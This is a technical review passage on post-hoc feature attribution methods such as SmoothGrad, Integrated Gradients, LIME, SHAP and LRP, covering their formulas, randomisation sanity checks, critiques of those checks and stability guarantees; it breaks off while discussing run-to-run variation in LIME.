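# Improving feature attribution and post-hoc explanation methods: saliency maps, LIME, SHAP and LRP

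## What feature attribution does and what the manifesto asks for

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a table column, contributed to the output. For images, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the picture, called a saliency map. LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are among the best-known methods. They belong to explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make AI models understandable to people.

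All of these methods are post-hoc, meaning that they explain a trained model without changing it. The alternative is to train what the literature calls an ante-hoc explainable model, one that people can understand directly, such as a small decision tree. LIME and the general form of SHAP use only the model's inputs and outputs, while gradient methods and LRP need access to the network's internals.

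A heatmap can expose a model that is right for the wrong reason. For instance, it may show that a classifier recognises pictures of horses by a copyright watermark that many of them carry. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2024), a manifesto by 19 authors, counts such discoveries as the great success of attribution. It also lists the weaknesses of attribution among 28 open problems in XAI.

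Nobody knows the correct scores for a real network, so researchers look for properties that correct scores should have. One such property is faithfulness, which is how well the scores match what the model does when features disappear or change. A common way to measure it is the occlusion test, in which the tester hides the highest-scored features first, a few at a time, for example by painting them grey, and records the model's output after each step. If the scores are faithful, the output should fall faster than when the tester hides features in random order.

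Stability is how little an attribution changes when the input or a setting changes slightly, or when the random seed changes. One way to measure it for input changes is to find the largest shift in the scores over all inputs within a small distance of the original. Stability alone is little evidence that a method works, since a method that returned the same heatmap for every picture would be perfectly stable.

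### How the methods compute a score

Write $f(x)$ for the output to explain, usually the network's score for one class, and $\phi_i$ for the score of feature $i$. Many methods also need a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image or the average row of a table. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the whole family into one notation and show that most of its members aim at the same total:

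$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

The scores should add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. This property is called completeness. It doesn't specify how to divide that difference among the features, and the methods divide it differently.

The **gradient map** is the oldest and cheapest, and it does not aim at completeness at all. Its score is the slope of the output with respect to each feature, often without the sign:

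$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for every pixel at once. In deep networks, however, slopes can jump about between almost identical inputs, and the maps look noisy. **SmoothGrad** adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to the input many times and averages the slopes:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

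The user picks $\sigma$, the spread of the noise. The average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed copy of the model, so a larger $\sigma$ gives a smoother map, but of a function that is further from the original. Some versions average the absolute values of the gradients, and Sarpong and Commey point out that the result is then no longer the gradient of any smoothed model.

**Integrated Gradients**, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, collects slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Let $p_\alpha = x' + \alpha(x-x')$ be the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along that line, and $\partial_i f$ the slope with respect to feature $i$. The score is the average slope on the way, times the distance that the feature travels:

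$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f(p_\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the output moves from $f(x')$ to $f(x)$, and its rate of change at each point is the sum over features of slope times $(x_i - x'_i)$. Integrating this rate gives the full difference, $f(x) - f(x')$. In practice, the software approximates the integral with a sum over some 20 to 300 points. Users easily miss that with a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero regardless of its effect on the output, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero.

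**LIME** needs no gradients. It makes many copies of the input with some features switched off, asks the model for a prediction on each, and fits a simple linear model to the answers. A string $z$ of ones and zeros records which features a copy keeps, and $x_z$ is the copy itself. The linear model is $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$, and LIME chooses its coefficients to minimise

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(x_z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

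The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original, and the penalty $\Omega$ limits the linear model to few enough terms to read. The coefficients $\phi_i$ are the attribution. They depend on what replaces a missing feature, how many copies LIME draws and how quickly the weights fall off with distance.

**SHAP** borrows the Shapley value, a rule from 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the features are the players. A value function $v(S)$ states what the model's output is when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With $d$ features in all, forming the set $N$, feature $i$ receives

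$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is what feature $i$ adds when it joins the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the chance that exactly those features come before $i$ in a random order, so the Shapley value is the average amount a feature adds over all orders. For $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the first feature to join adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each gets a score of 1/2. If the baseline changes to $(1,0)$, the scores become 0 and 1 even though the model and prediction stay the same, because only the second feature now differs from its baseline value.

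Four conditions single out the Shapley value once $v$ is given: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable features get the same score, a feature that never adds anything gets zero, and the scores for the sum of two games are the sums of the scores in each game. These conditions do not determine $v$. One common choice fills in the missing features from reference data regardless of the known ones, which can produce impossible rows, such as a 20-year-old customer with 30 years at the bank. Another averages the model's output over cases that match the known features. This avoids impossible rows but requires estimating how all the features depend on one another. The two choices agree when the features are independent but can otherwise differ widely.

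The other difficulty is computation time. The exact sum runs over every subset of features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. KernelSHAP estimates the Shapley values from a sample of subsets, using LIME's regression with a special set of weights and no penalty. TreeSHAP computes them exactly and fast, but only for models built from decision trees.

**LRP** starts from the output, which holds an amount of relevance equal to $f(x)$, and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, its inputs share that amount in proportion to what each of them fed in:

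$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $j$. The shares add up to the relevance being divided. The total relevance therefore stays the same from layer to layer, which is called conservation of relevance, and the pixel scores sum to $f(x)$.

The basic rule produces very large relevance scores when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 receives contributions of 3 and −2.9. Their sum is 0.1, so the rule assigns them relevances of 30 and −29. A variant called the ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator. With a constant of 0.1, the shares shrink to 15 and −14.5, but they now sum to 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost and conservation is only approximate. Another variant, the γ-rule, gives extra weight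 to positive contributions. Users normally combine several rules in one network, and the choice of rules affects the explanation. For example, Sarpong and Commey report that in a network of ReLU units (which pass positive values and block negative ones) without bias terms, using the ε-rule in every layer yields little more than the gradient times the input.

### One function, several answers

A function of one feature is enough to separate the methods. Sarpong and Commey use $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, with baseline 0. The curve climbs steeply from zero and then flattens out. At $x = 1$ the output is 0.993 above the baseline output, and the single feature is responsible for all of it. Yet the slope there is $5e^{-5}$, or 0.034, and a gradient map would show the feature as almost irrelevant. The name for this effect is saturation. Integrated Gradients also picks up the steep part of the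 curve and recovers the difference:

$$(1-0)\int_0^1 5e^{-5\alpha}\,d\alpha = 1 - e^{-5} = 0.993$$

The same function shows how much the settings contribute to a score.

| Method and setting | Score at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.034 |
| SmoothGrad, noise σ = 0.1 | 0.038 |
| SmoothGrad, noise σ = 0.5 | 0.767 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0, exact | 0.993 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0, sum over 20 points | 0.874 |
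| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0, sum over 300 points | 0.985 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0.5, exact | 0.075 |
| Shapley value, baseline 0 | 0.993 |

(The two sums take the slope at the far end of each step.)

The errors in the sums are numerical, and more points or a better summation rule will remove them. The figures 0.993 and 0.075 are both correct, and they differ because the first is for the change from 0 to 1 and the second is for the change from 0.5 to 1. The gradient of 0.034 also correctly describes the effect of a slight change at $x = 1$. It misleads only a reader who takes it for the feature's share in the prediction.

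### What the manifesto lists, and its remedy

The manifesto's main technical complaint is that attribution results depend on settings. Longo and colleagues sort their problems into nine categories, and the one headed "improving current XAI methods" opens with attribution. They observe that the results change with internal settings such as baselines, with the output format and with assumptions about the model. LIME and SHAP results depend on the range of the perturbations. Many gradient-based methods need a suitable sampling interval, which is the problem with the 20-point sum above. LRP needs to be adjusted to the layer. Some methods are also slow because they must run the model many times for a single explanation.

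Another complaint is that pixel-level maps often do not suit laypeople, and that even experts learn from them only where the model found its evidence. In an example from Longo and colleagues, a model classes a 20-year-old as a young adult, and the heatmap highlights the person's teeth. The map does not show whether the model relied on the teeth's white colour or on the smile. Readers can learn even less from maps of sensor readings or biological sequences.

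The other three problems in the category are the reliance of concept-based methods on concepts that people must define in advance, artefacts in images synthesised to show what a network has learned, and explanations that can change when the input changes slightly. In the preprint of *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) listed 27 problems, three of them in this category. For the published version, they moved concept-based learning here from the category on new types of AI and replaced it there with a problem about explaining models that many computers train jointly.

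To improve attribution, the manifesto proposes running several explanation methods together so that each makes up for the weak points of the others. The methods would "negotiate, like in a market" and settle on a majority view or, as the manifesto prefers, on a list of hypotheses, each with a plausibility based on the votes. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside a network, would add independent evidence. The published version, unlike the preprint, also suggests taking attributions from ante-hoc explainable models, which avoid some of the sensitivity and computation.

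Longo and colleagues present all this as "solution ideas" in a single paragraph, with no voting rule and no experiment. A rule would have to combine attributions that measure different things. For the product $x_1x_2$, one method with baseline $(0,0)$ gives (1/2, 1/2) and another with baseline $(1,0)$ gives (0, 1). Their average, (1/4, 3/4), is right for an even mixture of the two baselines but for neither baseline alone. If the portfolio consists of a gradient and a Shapley value, the average has no such interpretation, because a gradient is a slope and a Shapley value is a share of a difference. A list of hypotheses works better, provided that each entry names its baseline. Voting can cancel independent errors, but not an error that most of the methods share. LIME, KernelSHAP and simple occlusion could share such an error because they all query the model on inputs with pieces missing. The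 suggestion about ante-hoc models helps only where such a model can do the job, and it replaces the post-hoc method instead of improving it.

Sarpong and Commey also dispute part of the diagnosis. They argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that it is correct for a score to change with the baseline, because changing the baseline changes the question being asked. They blame researchers who do not state the baseline or who present one result as the canonical one. They propose a ten-item checklist for papers, which covers the baseline, the value function, the number of samples and the outcome of at least one sanity check. This answers the complaint about baselines in the table above, but it is less help to someone who has to act on an explanation and has no reason to prefer one baseline to another.

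### Definitions before methods

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), that XAI researchers have worked in the wrong order, building methods before settling what an explanation is for and how to recognise a good one. Feature attribution is one of their main examples because it has no agreed formal definition. LIME, for instance, requires the user to choose a neighbourhood, but nobody has made explicit which aspect of the explanation that choice should control. They contrast this with counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the input that would alter the prediction. That goal is explicit, so anyone can check whether a method has reached it.

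On this view, a portfolio of methods is premature because there is no agreed question for the methods to vote on. This criticism fits LIME better than SHAP, since the Shapley value is exactly defined and provably unique once the value function is fixed. But SHAP has no agreed way to get from a user's purpose to a value function. Moshkovitz and colleagues want priority given to definitions, the properties an explanation must have, evaluation tied to a task, and a route from the explanation to some action. They do not ask for a halt to work on methods, and they exempt research on model internals that aims at scientific understanding.

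The manifesto supports its diagnosis with two surveys. In the first, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from recent editions of three leading machine-learning conferences. The main contribution was a new method in 77% of the papers, while 11% formally defined what they were trying to achieve. Experiments on faithfulness appeared in 56% and a user study in 11%. The model recorded what the papers claim, without judging whether the claims hold. Its answers matched the researchers' own on 88% of 25 paper-and-question pairs, a small check for a survey of this size. Only about a quarter of the papers were mainly about post-hoc explanation, and 18% were about feature attribution or saliency maps, so the 77% figure is weak evidence about attribution.

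The second survey, which bears more directly on attribution, covers 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods, 24 of them academics. Feature attribution was the most popular class of methods, with 24 users, who named 16 techniques between them. Respondents could give several reasons for choosing their method. Eighteen said that it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 that it was popular, and 10 that rigorous research supported it. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and nine were unsure how to set the method's parameters. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those expected them to be right because they matched what they already believed.

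Even so, 26 of the 34 said that the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more willing to take part, and that people in earlier research were enthusiastic about explanations they had misread. With 34 respondents, the percentages could easily differ in another sample. Still, the survey shows that a user can find an attribution helpful without having a way to tell whether it is right.

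One of the three objections the paper considers is that many existing methods are too flawed to build theory on, so the field should drop them and try new ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that by foundations they mean goals and standards for future methods, not theorems about current ones. Another objection is that new methods help practitioners now, whereas foundations may take years. They agree that new methods help sooner, but argue that the work clear principles would save by avoiding dead ends would outweigh what a series of small improvements can deliver. They offer no example from XAI to support this prediction.

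The third objection is that deep learning advanced by trial and error, with its theory still catching up, and explanation methods might mature in the same way. The manifesto replies that deep learning always had a measure of success, because anyone could see whether a new network predicted better than the old one. It argues that XAI has no such measure, and that more methods will add to the confusion.

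Much of the disagreement with the manifesto depends on that claim. If some test can reliably distinguish good attributions from bad ones, researchers can fix methods one at a time and use evidence to choose which ones to include in a portfolio. Moshkovitz and colleagues doubt that current tests can do this. Hiding features, retraining a model without them, and replacing its trained weights with random ones each measure something different, and a method can pass one of these tests and fail another.

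## Whether an attribution depends on the trained model

A trained network differs from an untrained network of the same design only in its weights, so an explanation of what the network learned must change when those weights are destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this premise in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. As a warning, they used the example of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Its output closely resembles some saliency maps and often traces the object that the network named, so someone who judges maps by eye could accept one that has nothing to do with the model.

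In the **model randomisation test**, the tester computes the attribution for an image, replaces the weights of the top layer (the one nearest the output) with random numbers, and computes the attribution again. The tester repeats this for each layer below until the whole network is random, comparing each new map with the original. A variant randomises only one layer each time and leaves the others as trained.

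In the **data randomisation test**, the tester shuffles the labels of the training set, which breaks their link to the images, and trains a new copy of the network on them. Large networks can memorise random labels, and Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled training set, although the networks' accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They compared the maps from the networks trained on shuffled labels with those from networks trained on the true labels. If an explanation of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly reassigned diagnoses, it does not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

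For the first test they used Inception v3, a large network trained on the photographs of ImageNet, and randomised it in 17 steps. They ran both tests on small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing). They measured similarity in four ways:

- the rank correlation between the pixel scores of the two maps, with their signs
- the same correlation after dropping the signs
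- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch
- the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of edges

As a check on the measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 images with random noise, and all four came out close to zero.

### What passed and what failed

Two of the methods they tested need an introduction. **Guided Backpropagation** computes a gradient map with one change. At each ReLU unit, the ordinary backward pass lets the gradient $g$ through if the unit's activation $a$ is positive. Guided Backpropagation also requires the gradient itself to be positive, so the unit passes on

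$$g \cdot \mathbf{1}[a > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[g > 0]$$

The maps are crisp and easy on the eye. **Grad-CAM** works on the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps $A^k$ record where in the image the network found pattern $k$. It averages the gradient of the class score $S$ over the $Z$ positions of each feature map and uses the averages as weights:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map} = \max\Bigl(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

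The software stretches the resulting coarse map to the size of the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the Guided Backpropagation map to add detail.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the model randomisation test because their maps changed substantially when layers were randomised. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed on every network, as their maps hardly changed however many layers were random. For a network that estimates children's bone age from X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a completely random network. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work by Nie, Zhang and Patel, which found that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

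Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after many blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, and similarity stayed high on SSIM, on the histograms and on the rank correlation without signs. The signed rank correlation, however, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Gradient times input behaved the same way because it multiplies each gradient by the pixel value. A black pixel, with value 0, scores zero in any network, while a bright pixel tends to get a large score, whose sign is random if the network is random. Ranking the pixels without signs therefore keeps bright pixels at the top and black ones at the bottom, which preserves the picture, whereas including the signs scatters the bright pixels to both ends. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also multiplies by the pixel value. Its attributions depend on the weights,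 but displaying them without signs hides much of that dependence.

The data randomisation test, which used a network trained on random labels, gave similar results. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

### Is the method at fault, or the task?

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) agree that an attribution should depend on the trained model, but dispute the conclusion that Guided Backpropagation fails this test. An MNIST image contains a digit on an empty background. A map for the trained network should highlight the digit, and a map for a random network may reasonably do so too, since there is nothing else to respond to. Similar maps therefore don't show whether the method is sensitive to the model. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both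 what the trained model learns and which images the tester uses. The remedy is to compare maps task by task, including on tasks where maps for a trained and a random network should highlight different regions.

Yona and Greenfeld built several tasks. In one, half of the digits lack their bottom half, and the network has to tell the damaged digits from the whole ones. In another, each image joins two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determines the label. On these tasks, the Guided Backpropagation maps of trained and random networks clearly differed. For the image pairs, the trained network's map focused on the espresso, while the random network's map covered both halves. Plain gradients did equally well, so the tests gave Yona and Greenfeld no reason to prefer either method.

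The evidence consists of example maps for two methods, without similarity scores. One clear case of dependence is enough to refute the general claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model, and these maps provide one. The result is of little help with ordinary photographs of a single centred object, because there the map looks much the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

### Noise does well, and random top layers leave much intact

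A more damaging criticism concerns the scoring. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the scores in corresponding patches of the two maps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the covariance cannot be negative, the expected similarity is lowest when it is zero, which is what two unrelated patches of random noise have. A "method" that ignores both model and image and draws fresh noise each time would therefore get the best possible score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave rather like noise, so part of their good showing may come from this and not from any closer connection to the model.

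The network can be written as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and $g$ is the upper layers, which are randomized. If $\phi$ does not respond to a patch of lake or grass, neither does the whole network, whatever the weights in $g$. A faithful map should therefore leave that patch blank both before and after randomization. Exact Shapley values must do the same, because they assign zero to any feature that never changes the output.

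Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two equally large groups of inputs, one ten times as strong as the other. When the strong group's total is positive, the chance that the weak group outweighs it is about 3%, according to the formula in Binder and colleagues. With a hundred times as many weak inputs as strong ones, the chance rises to 25%, so the strong inputs are likely but not certain to dominate. Skip connections preserve still more by carrying activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34 network, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. Because the model had changed little, a faithful explanation of it should also have changed little.

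The 2022 preprint also reports occlusion tests on three networks, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images, in which regions were hidden by replacing them with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, almost the reverse of the ranking by SSIM. Several of the researchers helped invent LRP, which does badly in the randomisation test, but the argument about noise doesn't depend on their preferences. The occlusion result is weaker support because, as the researchers acknowledge, blurred patches also make the images less like those the network was trained on.

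Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test should only be used to check whether randomisation affects the map. Lower similarity after randomisation doesn't prove that a method is better. Even if the map changes, the result needs careful interpretation, because pure noise also changes from one run to the next.

### Two repaired tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the measurement. They call the original procedure the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) and propose two replacements.

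**Smooth MPRT** removes noise before comparing attributions by averaging them over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, for both the trained and the randomised network. It then measures similarity as before. It also randomises from the bottom layer up, so that trained lower layers no longer feed the random ones. As the criticism predicts, averaging worsened the results of gradient methods most, and it barely changed those of Guided Backpropagation and one version of LRP. But the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 in VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 in ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for only a small part of the differences between methods.

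**Efficient MPRT** gives up comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into bins, computes the share $p_b$ of pixels in each bin $b$, and measures how disordered the map is by its entropy, $\xi = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b$. The result is the relative rise in entropy from the trained network's map $e$ to the map $\hat e$ of a fully random network:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

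The reasoning is that a random network has nothing orderly to explain, so its map should be more disordered. The test needs only two attributions per image. However, entropy ignores where the scores are. If randomisation moved every score to a different pixel, the two histograms would be identical and $q$ would be zero, as if the map had not changed. Efficient MPRT therefore cannot replace the original yes-or-no test.

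Hedström and colleagues applied the revised test to ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. Guided Backpropagation now ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, and no method ranked first on all four. They included random scores as a control, which should rank last. The control did worse than under the original test, but in some settings LRP with the ε-rule, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad did slightly worse still.

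To compare the tests, they checked whether each gave steady results when the input or weights were disturbed slightly and different results when they were disturbed severely. Efficient MPRT was the most reliable in nine of 16 settings and Smooth MPRT in the other seven. The original MPRT was never the most reliable, but the leads were often within the margin of error, and no test averaged above 0.74 on a reliability scale from 0 to 1.

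The test's graded scores are unreliable for ranking methods. The yes-or-no version is easier to defend, but all ten methods passed it, including Guided Backpropagation, because their attributions changed at least somewhat when the weights were randomized.

### The test in use

Researchers still use the randomisation test, sometimes to support claims it can't establish. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which describes an image classifier called HiT, reports low similarity between maps before and after randomisation and cites this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Low similarity shows that the map depends on the weights, but a wrong map can depend on them too. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents a variant of gradient times input whose maps go almost blank when only the final layer is randomised. It is far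 from obvious that they should, because the lower layers still detect most of what they did before.

The objections matter most for a result that looks like a failure. Saini, Manikandan and Omana (2026), in *FedXCrop*, trained a MobileNetV2 network to recognise crop diseases from photographs of leaves. They randomised it from the top down and computed the rank correlation between the original and the new maps:

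| Parts with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier (the final layer) | 0.392 | 0.746 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.365 | 0.808 |
| Also blocks 14 to 17 | 0.291 | 0.321 |
| Also blocks 10 to 13 | 0.145 | 0.234 |
| Also blocks 6 to 9 | 0.178 | 0.202 |
| Whole network | 0.177 | 0.256 |

The first two rows don't establish Saini and colleagues' conclusion that SmoothGrad "partly fails" and that low-level image structure determines much of its map, independently of what the classifier learned. The classifier and the last block of MobileNetV2 only recombine patterns detected by earlier blocks, so randomizing their weights doesn't affect the detection of spots, veins and edges. By Binder's argument, the correlation should be high in this case. The study also averaged absolute gradients, and dropping the signs raises similarity. The correlation fell to 0.321 once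 blocks 14 to 17, just below the last block, were random too, so the map does depend on learned weights.

Grad-CAM's early fall is weaker evidence than it appears, because in this network its weights $\alpha_k$ are the classifier's own weights up to a constant, so randomizing the classifier scrambles them immediately. When the whole network is randomized, the two methods differ by only 0.08. The check used one trained network and 40 images, all of apple leaves.

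If a saliency map barely changes when the classifier's trained weights are replaced with random ones, it is unlikely to show a farmer why the network chose one disease over another. Comparing SmoothGrad maps for two diseases from the same trained network would test this directly.

Similar maps can also come from different calculations. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes a backward method such as LRP as a distribution of paths from the output to the input, and measures the distance between two distributions. This distance distinguished trained networks from randomised ones even where their heatmaps looked alike. It may help researchers who study the calculation itself, but it doesn't help users who see only the heatmap.

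### LIME and SHAP

There is little evidence on LIME and SHAP. Adebayo and colleagues mention SHAP only as related work. Hedström and colleagues did not test LIME, and the only SHAP method they tested was GradientSHAP, which estimates its scores from gradients. The tested methods closest to LIME search for the parts of an image to mask. Their maps became less similar to the trained model's maps as more layers were randomized, according to *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020).

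LIME and KernelSHAP would probably pass the model randomisation test. Unlike Guided Backpropagation, which discards part of the gradient, they use only the model's predictions, so their scores will normally change if randomisation changes those predictions. Passing would therefore be weak evidence in their favour, and it would not show whether the altered inputs were sensible. The model randomisation test does not apply to TreeSHAP as it stands, because decision trees have no layers of weights to randomise, but the data randomisation test does, because trees can be trained on shuffled labels.

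## Whether an attribution survives small changes of input and settings

An attribution can depend on the trained weights and still be too fragile to use. It may change when the user adds faint noise to the image, reruns the method with another random seed, or picks another baseline. These changes have different causes, so fixing one often doesn't help with the others.

### Nearly identical images, different maps

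Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered every colour value by 8 on a scale of 255. The predicted class did not change, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that works with changes from a baseline. Noise chosen to disturb the map as much as possible had a larger effect. In a photograph of a trailer truck, it moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck.

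The maps look more alike than the 30% figure suggests. A thousand pixels is about 2% of such an image, and Ghorbani and colleagues note that random noise altered small patches of the map but not its overall shape. Only the optimised noise moved the highlights elsewhere.

The cause is curvature. When the input changes by a small amount $\delta$, the slopes change by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient map never changes. The simplest model that can go wrong is $f(x) = g(w \cdot x)$, a weighted sum followed by a curved function. Each slope then changes by the relative amount

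$$\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}\,(w\cdot\delta)$$

If every $\delta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $w_i$, then $w\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. For a weight vector of length 1, $\sum_i |w_i|$ can reach $\sqrt{d}$, or about 388 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Many changes too small to see can therefore add up to a large change in $w\cdot x$. In this model all the slopes change by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. A deep network combines many such units with different factors, so the ranking changes too.

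Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are broken. Each gradient map correctly gives the network's slopes at one input, and those slopes differ between the two inputs. *ExSum* (2022) illustrates the same point more simply with a decision tree that splits on one feature at its root. Two inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 for that feature go down different branches. The branches may use entirely different features, so a correct explanation has to change between the two inputs.

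An attribution's instability is evidence against it only when the attribution is less stable than the model. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) shows that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, its worst error near the input is at least as large as the gap between the two sensitivities. Smoothing can help in that case, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cites a proof that, under some assumptions, smoothing makes an explanation both more stable and more faithful.

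If the model itself is erratic, smoothing the map hides the problem. A doctor who sees the highlights jump between two almost identical scans learns that the network is erratic, but cannot use either map to choose where to take a biopsy. The solution is then to change the network, and Ghorbani and colleagues suggest training methods that limit its curvature.

### Guarantees of stability

SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies but gives no guarantee. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, provide one for each pixel, whatever the attribution method. They add random noise to the image 100 times, compute the attribution each time, and count how often a pixel lands in the top K% of scores. If the true share is almost certainly above a threshold $\tau$, they certify the pixel as important. If the pixel falls outside the top K% that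 reliably, they certify it as unimportant. Otherwise they abstain. The certificate holds for every change to the image whose Euclidean length is below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, $R$ is 0.10.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods on five ImageNet networks, with 100 images. For maps computed at the input, they could certify the most pixels for RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the output, and the second most for LRP. They could certify almost none for the gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input.

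A radius of 0.10 is very small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the random changes in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiment have a length of about 12, some 120 times the radius. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed map, not to the map a user gets from a single run.

A certified map can also be uninformative. When Anani and colleagues computed gradient maps at the last spatial layer of a ResNet-18 network, they could certify many pixels because the maps showed nearly the same grid pattern for every image. They then joined four photographs of different classes into one picture and asked for an explanation of one class. The certified pixels of the gradient maps fell in the correct quarter about as often as expected by chance. RISE and LRP did well on this test as well as on stability, which is better evidence for them than stability alone.

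Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, certify a different property, the stability rate. They show the model only the top-scored quarter of the features, then reveal a few more at random. The rate is the chance that the prediction stays the same. In one example, the network recognised a loggerhead sea turtle from the patches LIME selected, but revealing three more changed the prediction to "coral reef". By their formula, 150 random trials are enough to estimate the rate to within 0.1 with 90% confidence, for any model.

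Earlier certificates of this kind required a heavily smoothed model. For example, if the smoothing keeps each patch with a probability of only 1/4, the certificate covers at most two extra patches, and the model loses accuracy. Jin and colleagues avoid that loss of accuracy by accepting a probability instead of a guarantee for every case. On image models, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than gradient-based methods, while on a language model the methods were hard to tell apart. A high rate shows that the selected features are enough to keep the prediction the same, but not that the scores would stay stable if the input were noisy.

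### Why two runs of LIME disagree

LIME can give different explanations for the same input and model, because each run draws new randomly altered copies of the input. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction by a model that classifies breast tumours from 30 measurements. Each run used 1,000 copies and returned five features, but only three features appeared consistently across runs.

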